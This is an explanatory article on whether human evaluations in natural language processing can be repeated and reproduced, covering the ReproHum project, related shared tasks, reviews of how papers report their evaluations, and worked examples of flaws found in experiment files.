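# Reproducibility of human evaluation in natural language processing and the ReproHum project

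## What it means to repeat a human evaluation

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, for example by translating, summarising or answering questions. To test whether one system writes better than another, researchers often run a human evaluation, a study in which people judge the systems' output by rating, comparing, labelling or counting. Researchers who study reproducibility examine whether others can repeat such a study and whether they get the same result. ReproHum, a project with UK public funding, examined this for published NLP research with about 20 partner laboratories.

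### A small example

Suppose that two systems, A and B, each summarise the same four news articles. Three people read all eight summaries and rate each one for fluency, from 1 (barely readable) to 5 (reads like the work of a good writer). Their ratings might look like this:

| Article | Ratings of system A's summary | Ratings of system B's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4 |
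| 3 | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |

Each summary is an item, and fluency is the quality criterion. The three people are the evaluators, whom papers also call annotators, participants or raters. The average of a system's twelve ratings is its system-level score, which is 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B. A paper would normally report those two scores and conclude that A writes more fluently.

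Here, an experiment is the assessment of one set of systems on one quality criterion and one dataset. If the same three people also rated the summaries for informativeness, the study would contain two experiments. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) therefore counted 28 experiments in 20 papers.

Rating every summary separately is direct quality estimation. The researchers could instead have used relative quality estimation, showing each evaluator the two summaries of an article side by side and asking which was more fluent. The item is then the pair, and a system's score might be the share of comparisons it wins. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) also classes ranking as relative quality estimation, along with best–worst scaling, in which the evaluator picks the best and worst of several outputs. A direct rating depends on what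 each evaluator takes a "4" to mean. A relative choice avoids that problem but does not record whether both summaries were bad. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined, 20 used direct judgments.

### Why other methods depend on human judgments

Researchers also score text automatically, for example by counting how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Such metrics are inexpensive, but researchers have to show that the scores track quality. They usually do this by scoring a set of systems with both the metric and human evaluators, then checking how well the two sets of scores correlate. This is called meta-evaluation, and it makes the human scores the reference. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, call human evaluation the field's "litmus test" for this reason.

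Language models that act as judges have not removed the dependence. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and found that model judges increasingly supplement or replace human evaluators, while researchers still use human judgments to check the judges. Going by their counts, 61% of papers on long-form text generation used human evaluation in 2023 (446 of 731), 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025 (872 of 2,018). The share fell, but the number of papers nearly doubled over the period. (Three language models sorted the papers by majority vote, so the counts are approximate.)

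Belz and colleagues argue that if nobody knows how reproducible human evaluations are, then nobody knows how reliable they are, and the same doubt applies to every metric that researchers have validated against them. An unstable human evaluation could make a bad metric look good or a good one look bad. If one group of evaluators preferred system A and a second group preferred system B, a metric that ranked A first would agree with the first study and disagree with the second.

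### Agreement, repetition, scores and conclusions

The fluency study raises four separate questions. Did the three evaluators agree with each other? Could another lab run the experiment again? If it did, would the scores be close to 4.0 and 3.5? And would A still beat B?

A repeat evaluation can reproduce the conclusion without reproducing the scores, and vice versa. A stricter group of evaluators might give A 3.0 and B 2.5, each a full point below the original score, but A would still come out ahead. Another group might give A 3.67 and B 3.75. Those scores are within about a third of a point of the originals, but B now scores higher than A.

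Both patterns have occurred when researchers repeated earlier experiments to compare the results. In one machine translation study, evaluators marked the words affected by errors. *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) reports that when translation students repeated the work, the proportion of words they marked for major adequacy errors (failures to convey the source's meaning) was 48% higher on average. The three translation systems still ranked in the same order. In a text simplification study, evaluators rated how simple the output was. Repeating it produced scores closer to the originals than any other rating experiment in the comparison by Belz and colleagues, but the systems ranked in a different order.

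Papers report agreement between evaluators more often than anything else on this list, but Belz and colleagues reject it as a substitute for the rest, saying that it "falls far short" of establishing that a repeat would give similar results. Agreement compares people who worked under the same conditions. They filled in the same form, followed the same instructions and often came from the same place. If the form led everyone to give higher scores, agreement would not suffer. Three colleagues who have spent years editing each other's prose might agree perfectly on all eight summaries, and three strangers might also agree perfectly but give different scores.

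A reproduction can change many of these conditions at once, even when the team tries to follow the original closely. In one study from the 2021 shared task, colleagues from the authors' lab had rated descriptions of companies with a slider. In the reproduction, friends and acquaintances ticked boxes on a Google form. The ranking of the seven systems differed from the original on all four quality criteria. One such repeat is not enough to tell whether the people, the form or chance caused the difference. Agreement between raters could not have been used to check the reliability of the scores either, because each text received only one score.

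Low agreement also does not prove that a repeat would fail. Evaluators may differ a good deal over single summaries and still produce steady averages if there are enough items and their individual quirks cancel out. However well the evaluators agree, another lab needs the texts, the instructions and the form before it can start, and most papers do not make these available. Belz and colleagues estimate that others could rerun only about 5% of human evaluations from public information.

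### Repeatability and reproducibility

Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared definitions of reproducibility terms from six sources and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, calls it "reproducing" a result when a different team uses some of the original team's materials, and "replicating" it when the different team uses none. It previously defined the two words the other way round. Other writers distinguish the terms by whether the software or the data is the same, and few explain how similar two things must be to count as the same.

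ReproHum's researchers turned to metrology, the science of measurement, for definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) quotes the standard definitions from the 2012 edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM). The VIM defines both terms through precision, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree.

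- **Repeatability** is precision under conditions that stay the same: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the measurements taken over a short period.
- **Reproducibility** is precision under conditions that differ, for example in location, operators or measuring system. The VIM adds that a specification should give the conditions changed and unchanged, as far as is practical.

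Belz illustrates the difference between repeatability and reproducibility with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. In 2021 a staff member weighed it twice on pocket scales, getting 87.47 g and 87.37 g, then twice on bench scales, getting 88.1 g both times. The variation on the same scales relates to repeatability, and the larger gap between the two sets of scales relates to reproducibility. Museum records also hold two older readings of 92 g. Most of that difference is probably due to conservators cleaning the ring with a scalpel and acid in 1991, which meant later staff were weighing a slightly different object.

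The same scheme carries over to the fluency study. Write each measurement as a function that takes the thing to measure *m* (mean fluency), an object *O* (system A with its summaries), a time *t* and a set of conditions *C*, and returns a value *v*. After *n* measurements:

- repeatability: *R*⁰ = precision(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), where *C* is the same every time;
- reproducibility: *R* = precision(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), where at least one condition in *C* differs.

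Belz recommends estimating *R*⁰ first, since some variation occurs even when no conditions change, and only variation beyond that baseline is evidence that a changed condition mattered. Estimating the baseline is harder with people than with scales, because the same three evaluators might remember their first ratings if they rated the same eight summaries again a week later. Belz and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper, from 2011, that had rerun human evaluations of generated text with the same groups of evaluators. It covered two text generation tasks with two criteria each, and the correlations between the two runs were high, at 0.87 in one of the four experiments and above 0.94 in the other three. All four reproductions that Belz and colleagues collected in 2021 used different evaluators from the originals, so the results concern reproducibility in the VIM's sense, and there is no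 baseline to compare them with.

The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps repeatability and reproducibility as separate entries. The draft went out for a vote between April and July 2026.

ReproHum's own papers, however, use "repeatable" in two ways. In the metrological papers, repeatability is a quantity, the precision of measurements under unchanged conditions. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, by Belz and colleagues, calls an experiment repeatable if it can be run again with an identical design. An experiment whose evaluators gave very steady scores could do well in the first sense but fail in the second if its authors have since lost the texts, because nobody can run it again.

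From here on, "repeatable" means only that others can run an experiment again, because the information is available and no barrier such as cost prevents it. Results are reproducible if running the experiment again gives results close to the original ones. The VIM applies its terms to measurements, not conclusions, so a repeat study needs to check separately whether A still beats B.

### The shared tasks and ReproHum

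Much of the evidence comes from shared tasks, in which organisers set a problem and several teams work on it in parallel. REPROLANG, held at a language resources conference in 2020, asked teams to reproduce results from 11 papers. Ten of the targets were automatic scores, and the eleventh was a study of text simplification that included a human evaluation. When a team repeated that evaluation, the scores for grammaticality and preservation of meaning were both close to 15% lower than in the original study.

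REPROLANG also showed that teams with similar results can disagree about whether a reproduction succeeded, a problem that isn't specific to human evaluation. Four teams tried to reproduce the same paper on automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations from the published figures, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. Belz and colleagues point out in their review that the organisers had set no rule for deciding this. Later work therefore relied on numerical measures of closeness, first CV* and then QRA++.

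ReproGen, in 2021, was the first shared task on reproducing human evaluations. It covered natural language generation (NLG), the part of NLP concerned with producing text. Teams could repeat one of four chosen studies, whose authors had agreed to share materials and answer questions, or a study of their own. Nine teams registered and four submitted results. Reproducibility varied widely among the four, and Belz and colleagues called their conclusions about the causes "very tentative". Their caution was fair, since no two teams had repeated the same study and several conditions had changed in each reproduction. A second ReproGen followed in 2022.

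ReproHum was meant to overcome this limitation. Belz and colleagues argued that collecting more one-off reproductions would show general tendencies but could not measure how much a particular factor, such as the number of evaluators or their training, affects reproducibility. Measuring that requires equal numbers of reproductions with and without the factor. It also requires different teams to reproduce each study, because two reproductions of the same study can differ greatly. The plan was to start with conditions as close to the original as possible and relax them in later rounds, for example by replacing a 7-point scale with a 5-point one.

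The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funding body, paid for ReproHum. According to its website, the project aimed to assess how serious the reproducibility problem was, develop methods for testing reproducibility, and run more than 50 coordinated reproductions of human evaluations from the previous ten years. It also hoped to build international agreement on how to respond to the results. Anya Belz of Dublin City University worked on it with Ehud Reiter and Craig Thomson of the University of Aberdeen, among others. CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre that took part, gives the number of partner labs as 20 on its *ReproHum* page. Most partners were universities in Europe, North America, China and Japan, but researchers from Google, trivago and Dataminr also joined.

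Many of the partner labs reported their reproductions through ReproNLP, which succeeded ReproGen in 2023 and widened the scope from text generation to all of NLP. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) presented the first round in Varna, Bulgaria. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presented the second in Turin in May 2024, the month the ReproHum grant ended. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) added evaluations by language models for the first time, as a "sanity check" on the human results. The organisers expected that edition to be the last.

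## What published papers say about their human evaluations

A lab that wants to repeat a human evaluation has to start from the published paper. Several teams have read large numbers of papers and recorded which of the details needed to repeat an evaluation were missing.

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined the 165 papers with human evaluations that they found at specialist text generation conferences from 2000 to 2019. These papers contained 478 evaluations, counting each quality criterion separately. The papers did not name the criterion in 98 of them, did not define it in 279, and did not give the question that evaluators answered in 311. They almost never included the instructions. Even after several rounds of practice, the nine people who read the papers for the study needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper, and they often disagreed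 about which criterion an evaluation had measured. Their agreement on that question in the second test was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another lab can't ask new evaluators to judge the same thing if specialists can't tell what the original evaluators judged.

### The 5% estimate

In 2023, Belz and colleagues examined whether another lab could repeat published human evaluations. They drew 20 papers at random from 631 published at two major conferences, ACL and EMNLP, or in the journal TACL. The papers contained 26 experiments, and for each experiment they looked for 22 properties, using only the paper, its supplementary material and anything it linked to. The table gives a selection.

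| Property | Experiments where it was clear (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Dataset, language, task, quality criterion | 26 |
| Total number of items | 22 |
| Evaluators per item | 19 |
| Type of evaluator, such as students or crowdworkers | 14 |
| Total number of evaluators | 14 |
| Items per evaluator | 13 |
| Whether evaluators had to be native speakers | 10 |
| Whether evaluators saw a definition of the criterion | 5 |
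| Whether they had instructions or worked examples | 3 |
| Whether they did a practice task | 2 |
| Whether they had a training session | 1 |

The papers described their systems thoroughly but were vague about their evaluators. A property was clear if a reader could tell either way, so the last row means that one experiment made it clear whether its evaluators were trained and the other 25 did not. Many of those 25 probably had no training, since researchers seldom write down what they left out. Belz and colleagues also found training and instructions hard to classify, because almost every form has a line or two of guidance on it. They counted only instructions that went beyond the basics, and a looser rule would have given a higher number.

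The 5% figure comes from a separate test of whether the system outputs and the evaluators' form or interface were public for the same 20 papers. Both were public for one paper, and only one of the two was public for three others.

One in 20 is 5%, but the sample is too small to estimate the share precisely. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if a quarter of all such papers were repeatable, a random sample of 20 would contain one or none about one time in 40.

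The estimate is more secure than the random sample alone suggests, because that sample was a check on an earlier, larger count. Belz and colleagues started with 177 ACL and TACL papers from 2018 to 2022 and removed 61, mostly because these did not report a new human evaluation of system output. They judged that about 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to fill in all the properties. If that means six papers, the same kind of interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The two counts used different criteria for enough information, and they are not fully independent because the same team made both. Together, they still make a true share near 25% look unlikely.

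The estimate also depends on which papers the team included. The search required the words "human evaluation" and "participants", so it missed papers that used only terms such as "annotators" or "workers". The team had set aside 15 papers in advance because repeating their evaluations would have cost more than about $2,000, needed specialists such as doctors, or involved following people over time. Including those papers would lower the repeatable share slightly. Help from the original authors raised the share to about 20%.

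### Long-form generation papers, 2023–2025

Mei and colleagues review more recent work on long-form generation, meaning free text such as summaries, stories and dialogue, but not translation or code. They began with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, which a keyword search reduced to 8,408. Three language models then voted on which papers dealt with long-form generation, selecting 3,620, and which of those had people judge the output, selecting 1,891. Five people read a sample of 356 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. Of these, 72 were outside the review's scope, which left 284.

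The readers answered 37 questions about the first human evaluation in each paper. Twenty of the questions covered a core list of details that authors could report. The table shows how often papers included some of these details.

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Quality criteria | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Some information on evaluators' background | 71% |
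| Reason for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Guidelines for evaluators | 52% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Image or code of the interface | 28% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | just under 10% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Mei and colleagues did not expect papers to report every detail, since some do not apply to every study, but they thought most studies should report 15 or 16.

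A power analysis calculates, before a study, how many judgments are needed to detect a difference of a given size. None of the papers did one, and researchers seem to choose the size of a study by convention instead. The median number of evaluators was three, and 32% of the papers that gave a number used exactly three. The median number of items was 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040, and papers rarely explained the choice. About half the papers with more than one evaluator reported how well the evaluators agreed.

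Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also used language models as judges. They found no obvious sign that studies using people to check these models reported more about their human evaluations than the other studies did.

Human evaluation's share of long-form papers fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025 because long-form generation grew much faster than the use of human evaluation. Long-form papers rose from 31% of all papers at these conferences in 2024 to 50% in 2025, and most of the added papers had no human evaluation. The fall doesn't mean that researchers are giving up on human evaluation, since long-form papers that included one rose slightly as a share of all papers, from 19% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

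### Testing the review's own method

The readers deliberately gave a paper credit for any information about a detail, even if the information was inadequate. For example, "We recruited three annotators and paid them fairly" would presumably count as reporting payment. The percentages therefore overstate how often papers gave details that another lab could use.

Other scoring choices lowered the results. The answer sheet had one option for "no" and "not applicable", so a study with a single evaluator lost a point for not reporting agreement. Some of the 20 details also concerned optional steps, such as running a power analysis or filtering out careless answers, and a team that skipped a step had nothing to report. The median of 7 therefore reflects skipped steps and questions that did not apply as well as poor reporting, so the other 13 details can't all be counted as omissions. Still, 7 is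 less than half of the 15 or 16 that Mei and colleagues expected.

The 72 false positives are a fifth of the sample. The readers excluded them, so they do not distort the percentages in the table, but they do affect the yearly trend, which uses only the models' votes. The team also checked 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for having no human evaluation, and found that three did have one. If both error rates held in every year, the shares for 2024 and 2025 would drop to roughly 55% and 38%, and the decline over time would be smaller but still clear. The models may also have applied "long-form generation" more loosely to newer papers, which would inflate the denominator and is harder to rule out.

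The sample also leans towards ACL 2024, which supplied 135 of the 356 papers. The plan was to take about a fifth of the eligible papers from each conference, but the readers started before anyone had randomised the order.

Then there is the agreement between the readers, where the paper gives two sets of figures. The methods section of the June 2026 version reports 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

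κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here the two figures imply a *p*ₑ of about 61%. Chance agreement is that high because some answers were much more common than others, so 81% is less impressive than it sounds.

Later in the same paper, Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a template for reporting a human evaluation. It gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions. For the multiple-choice questions it gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3, but the methods section gives 0.52 and 0.46. In a January 2026 draft, the methods section has kappas of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.3, so most of the mismatch seems to arise because Mei and colleagues later updated the methods section but not the template. The 73% matches the agreement that all the readers had reached by the end of their training.

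The slip does not affect the findings, but it illustrates a limitation of reviews like this one. The template paragraph would score well on the 20 details even though some of its numbers are out of date.

The agreement test covered only five papers. After it, most papers had only one reader, with spot checks by a lead author. The appendix lists a standard error of 0.0013 for the share of papers with guidelines, which is far too small for a sample of this size. The correct value is about 0.03, in line with the range in the caption to the paper's main chart. The 52% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 58%, not counting any reading errors. Small differences between rows of the table mean little, but the gap between 98% and 11% is large enough to trust.

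### Why the reviews give different numbers

The reviews' figures differ most visibly on instructions for evaluators. Belz and colleagues could tell whether evaluators had any in 3 of 26 experiments (12%), while Mei and colleagues found guidelines in 52% of papers. In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) found 677 ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 2020 to 2022 that involved human evaluation, of which 202 (30%) had released their guidelines.

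The three teams counted different things, so their figures can't be compared to show progress over time. Belz and colleagues wanted more than basic guidance, while Mei and colleagues accepted any description of the task. Ruan and colleagues searched for words such as "guideline" and "screenshot", so they would have missed instructions under another name. They also seem to have counted only guidelines for text generation but divided by all human evaluation papers, which would make their figure of 30% too low.

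Ruan and colleagues then checked the quality of the published guidelines. Four trained students examined 227 sets for eight kinds of defect. Two students checked each set, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one defect in 77% of the sets. Most often, the guidelines described the task vaguely or did not explain what the ratings meant. Crowdworkers using one set had to choose the better of two image captions, where better meant "more descriptive and/or figurative", and were told that the choice was subjective. A lab could copy those instructions word for word and still get different results, because each new evaluator would have to decide how much figurative language should count. Nobody reran these evaluations with improved guidelines, so the 77% reflects the students' judgment of the text and does not measure how much harm the defects did.

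*Who Annotates in NLP?* deals better with details that do not apply. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, including tasks where people labelled data for a new dataset as well as evaluations of systems. For each task *t*, its score is

score(*t*) = |*R*ₜ| / |*A*ₜ|

where *A*ₜ is the set of details that apply to the task and *R*ₜ is the set of those that the paper reports. If only one person did the work, agreement drops out of *A*ₜ and the paper loses nothing for omitting it. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the reading. It matched a human consensus about as well as human readers matched each other (0.606 against 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance). The test covered 41 papers out of an initial 61, however, and the team had dropped the rest because people could not settle how many tasks they contained or found them too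 complicated. Performance on messy papers may be worse.

This larger review found that reporting had improved since 2018 but remained patchy. Papers often reported how they had recruited people and how much work those people did, but often left out training, language proficiency, pay and agreement, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. Mei and colleagues saw little change between 2023 and 2025, so a lot of the improvement may have come before 2023, or in work on datasets.

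Conference rules have not made all authors report how they ran their human evaluations. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) note that the checklists for ACL and for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, both ask about instructions and payment, but that asking about a practice does not show that authors have adopted it. Since 29% of papers report payment and 52% report guidelines, many authors evidently have not. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in these checklists themselves and that peer reviewers rarely check the answers.

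### What a complete paper would not guarantee

The 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for do not include the system outputs, so a paper could report all 20 and still leave another lab with nothing to show its evaluators. If a paper described its evaluation thinly but linked to every text and the original form, a competent lab could probably rerun most of it. The median of 7 therefore reflects how much readers can learn about a study, while the 5% estimate concerns whether they can run it again.

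Even when a study can be run again, its results may not hold, as the 2021 repeat of the company-description study showed. Good reporting makes such a failure visible and may help explain it, but it does not make evaluators more consistent.

Some missing details may also make no difference to the scores. Whether authors paid the colleagues who rated their texts matters for ethics and perhaps for motivation, but it might well not have changed the ratings. Belz and colleagues accept that not every experiment needs detailed instructions, and the same is true of training, since most people can say which of two sentences reads better without it. But for a criterion such as factual accuracy in a medical summary, leaving out the instructions could greatly change the scores.

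Counting omissions does not show which ones matter. Finding that out would require reproducing both well-reported and badly reported studies, then checking whether the reproductions of well-reported studies come closer to the original results. But nobody can repeat the studies with the largest gaps unless the original authors can still supply the missing details.

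## What authors could supply and what their files revealed

ReproHum needed experiments that its partner labs could repeat, so its researchers asked authors for details missing from 116 papers. They received everything they had asked for on 15 of the papers. When they checked the files behind six of the experiments, they found mistakes in all six.

### From 177 papers to 15

Belz and colleagues found 177 papers by keyword and narrowed them to the 116. They excluded six for exceeding their $2,000 cost limit and nine because they needed specialists or a long study. These limits reflect ReproHum's budget and contacts, so a richer lab with access to a hospital might be able to repeat some of those 15 studies.

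| Stage | Papers left | Reasons for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 177 | |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 | 6 too expensive; 9 needed specialists or a long study; most of the other 46 had no new human evaluation |
| Author replied | 45 | 71 authors never answered |
| Enough information to proceed | 20 | 16 authors could not send the outputs or the interface; correspondence stalled for 8; 1 paper was too unlike the rest |
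| Every property clear | 15 | Details still missing for 5 |

The first email asked for the outputs that the evaluators saw, the form or interface they used, the number and type of evaluators, and the total cost. If no answer came, the team wrote again after at least a week, and then a third time from a professor's account. Most replies came after the first or second email. The team found an address that accepted mail for at least one author of every paper but one, although some of these authors may no longer read mail sent there.

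Many of the authors who replied could not send anything. Most often, they had run the study as graduate students and had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. Some worked in commercial research groups that could not release the material for business reasons. Eight authors answered at first but then stopped. The team also dropped one paper because its systems detected changes in language use over time, which made its evaluation too different from the others.

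The 13% that Belz and colleagues report is 15 of 116 papers. They also report 17%, which counts the 20 papers that reached the detailed stage, and "about 20%", which seems to be the 17% rounded up. Adding the 15 papers excluded for practical reasons to the 116 would lower the 13% to about 11%.

### Why so few authors could help

In *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, Reiter (2023) called the lack of replies shocking. He suspected that many NLP authors see their papers mainly as "CV enhancers" and lose interest once they are published. That may be true of some, but a missing reply is weak evidence for it, because an author may have left research and never seen the email, or may have lost the files and not bothered to say so.

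An earlier study got more replies than ReproHum but not many more files. Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, examined 395 papers from the 2011 and 2016 ACL conferences and asked the authors for any code or data that the papers did not link to. About three in ten of their requests for code went unanswered, compared with six in ten of ReproHum's requests. They signed their emails with the name of a past president of the association that runs the conference and sent the reminder to every author, whereas ReproHum usually wrote to one author per paper.

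Even so, Wieling and colleagues obtained the code for only 18% of the 2011 papers they asked about and 36% of the 2016 papers. The reasons were that people had changed jobs, the code depended on a company's own tools, or the files were lost. For 17 papers, the authors promised to send code and never did. Code differs from the materials of a human evaluation, but the comparison suggests that more persistent emails would have brought ReproHum more replies without many more usable files. Asking sooner might have helped more, since the 2016 papers were about a year old when Wieling and colleagues requested the code, and the 2011 papers were about six.

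Researchers outside the project have had similar trouble. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2024 for *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025). Of the 36 who had recently tried to recreate a human evaluation, their own or someone else's, 26 had difficulty getting full details and 17 found that tools or other resources no longer existed. Yet 66% of all respondents said they always or frequently release full details of their human evaluations, including the interface and instructions.

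The survey answers are hard to reconcile with ReproHum's random sample, in which both the outputs and the form were public for only one paper in 20. People who answer a survey about reproducibility may be more careful than most, or may interpret "full details" loosely. Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that authors still released too little for others to repeat their work, despite the conference checklists.

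### Details that stayed unknown

The 20 papers that reached the detailed stage contained 28 experiments. For all but two of these, the team had to go back to the authors with further questions, usually several times. The total number of evaluators was still unclear for five experiments, as was whether the evaluators had received instructions. Four experiments remained unclear on each of these points: whether the evaluators had any training, whether they did a practice task, whether they had to be native speakers, and how many items each person judged. In some cases the team could not obtain even the exact set of outputs.

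Some answers changed how the team understood the papers. A few "expert annotators" turned out to be graduate students or colleagues of the authors. The team also learned by chance that authors had done things they never mentioned, and had to change its plans for the reproduction.

The authors were less able to answer the more detailed questions. Often nobody could say whether the evaluators had seen the items in random order. A lab repeating the experiment has to choose between a random and a fixed order, and a fixed order could favour whichever system comes first if evaluators grow stricter as they go.

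The 15 papers with no such gaps met only a minimum standard. Belz and colleagues point out that knowing these properties is enough to attempt to repeat an evaluation, but does not guarantee that it can be repeated.

### Flaws in the six experiments

ReproHum chose six of the 20 fully described experiments in those 15 papers. The six came from five papers and balanced the number of evaluators, the difficulty of the task, and the evaluators' training or expertise. To prepare the experiments for its partner labs, the team had to read scripts, forms and raw ratings that few people apart from the authors had looked at. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) sorted the problems they found into five types in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*.

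| Type of flaw | Experiments affected (of 6) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate exclusion of evaluators or ratings | 3 | Attention checks with no recorded rule for what counted as failing |
| Errors in code | 2 | A script that kept only the last error in each sentence |
| Errors in reporting | 2 | A paper that gave 50 inputs for each of two settings, when there were 25 for each |
| Flawed collection of responses | 1 | A form on which evaluators typed several scores into one cell |
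| Ethical flaws | 1 | Public data that included crowdworkers' account IDs |

The attention checks were meant to catch people who were clicking at random. In one case, the researchers checked only some evaluators and excluded those whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected. Anyone who failed could do no more work, but the researchers kept that person's earlier ratings. The researchers could not say exactly what the checks had been, so no other lab could repeat them.

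The form with several scores in one cell asked evaluators to count the sentences in a text and type one score per sentence, as a list such as "2,2,1". Evaluators sometimes entered two scores for a text with three sentences, so there was no way to tell which sentence they had skipped. Thomson and colleagues accept that this is more a design error than a mistake in running the experiment, but include it because it leads to bad data.

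Even with the authors' files, it can be difficult to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. In one experiment, the authors had not shuffled the items among the evaluators, although their files suggested that they had at least considered it. Without a plan written in advance, nobody else can tell whether they decided against shuffling or forgot.

Peer reviewers would have caught few of these problems. Reiter points out in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that reviewers usually cannot see the code or the raw ratings, and would seldom have time to check them anyway. Corrections after publication are also rare. TACL's editorial office told the team that the journal published only one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022.

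### Three errors worked through

Thomson and colleagues disguise most of their examples as evaluations of basketball reports, so that readers cannot identify the authors. In the first example, a script prepares items for crowdworkers, who will compare texts from a baseline, systems 1, 2 and 3, and human writers. Each source has its own file. The command that runs the script should pass `sys3.txt` for system 3, but it passes `sys2.txt` again.

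Anyone who runs that command will show the evaluators system 2's outputs twice, once labelled as system 3, and will never show them system 3's own outputs. The score for "system 3" would be a second measurement of system 2. The ratings may not look odd, because two systems often get similar scores.

The authors say they introduced the mistake while documenting the code, after they had run their experiment. If so, their published results are unaffected, but another lab that followed the public instructions exactly would test the wrong system and might report that the original result had failed to reproduce.

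The second error affects how a script counts mistakes. Suppose that an evaluator has marked four factual errors in two basketball reports:

| Game | Sentence | Position of first word | Wrong text | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 106 | Number |
| A | 1 | 12 | Friday | Name |
| A | 2 | 20 | 23 | Number |
| B | 1 | 6 | Orlando Magic | Name |

The script stores these in a dictionary, a structure that holds one value under each key. It has two levels, the game and then the sentence:

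`errors[game][sentence] = type`

The first row stores "Number" under game A, sentence 1. The second row has the same game and sentence, so "Name" replaces "Number" and the wrong score disappears from the data. The script ends up with three errors, two of names and one of a number, when the evaluator marked two of each. Adding the position as a third level gives every error its own place:

`errors[game][sentence][position] = type`

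The bug favors systems that make several errors in the same sentence. It counts three errors in one sentence as a single error, but counts them correctly if they are in three different sentences.

The third error comes from a seventh experiment, outside the six, which Thomson and colleagues include because it illustrates the problem well. Four evaluators rated the fluency of each sentence from 0 to 2. The researchers then treated as an outlier any rating more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the median. For a sentence with the ratings 2, 2, 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

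- The median rating is 1.5.
- The ratings lie 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 away from it.
- The MAD is the median of those distances, 0.5.
- The rule keeps ratings from 1 to 2 and drops the 0.

Thomson and colleagues give this sentence a deviation of 0.75, which is the mean of the distances instead of the median. That gives a range of 0.75 to 2.25, so the rule drops the 0 either way. Researchers usually drop only ratings more than three MADs from the median, which would keep all four. Thomson and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four numbers.

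Dropping the 0 raises the sentence's average from 1.25 to 1.67 and makes the evaluators seem to agree more than they did. For another sentence, rated 1, 1, 2 and 0, the rule removes the 2 and the 0 and leaves two identical ratings. For a third, rated 2, 2, 0 and 0, it removes nothing because every rating is exactly one MAD from the median.

Across the three sentences, 4 of the 18 possible pairs of ratings match before the exclusions and 4 of 10 match afterwards. Agreement almost doubles, although no evaluator changed a rating. ReproHum researchers found the exclusion rule only because they could not reproduce the paper's published figures from its raw ratings.

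### From "all but one" to "every one"

The two main papers about these flaws report different numbers of flawed experiments. Belz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "all but one" of the six selected experiments had flaws and that they were still discovering more. Two days before they presented the paper that May, Reiter reported that a partner lab had found a flaw in the sixth. Thomson and colleagues could therefore write the following year that every experiment was flawed.

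The count rose because people kept looking, and something similar has happened in medicine. Thomson and colleagues cite J. B. Carlisle, who checked clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found flaws in 44% of those for which he had individual patient data and 2% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that many flaws can't be detected without the raw data.

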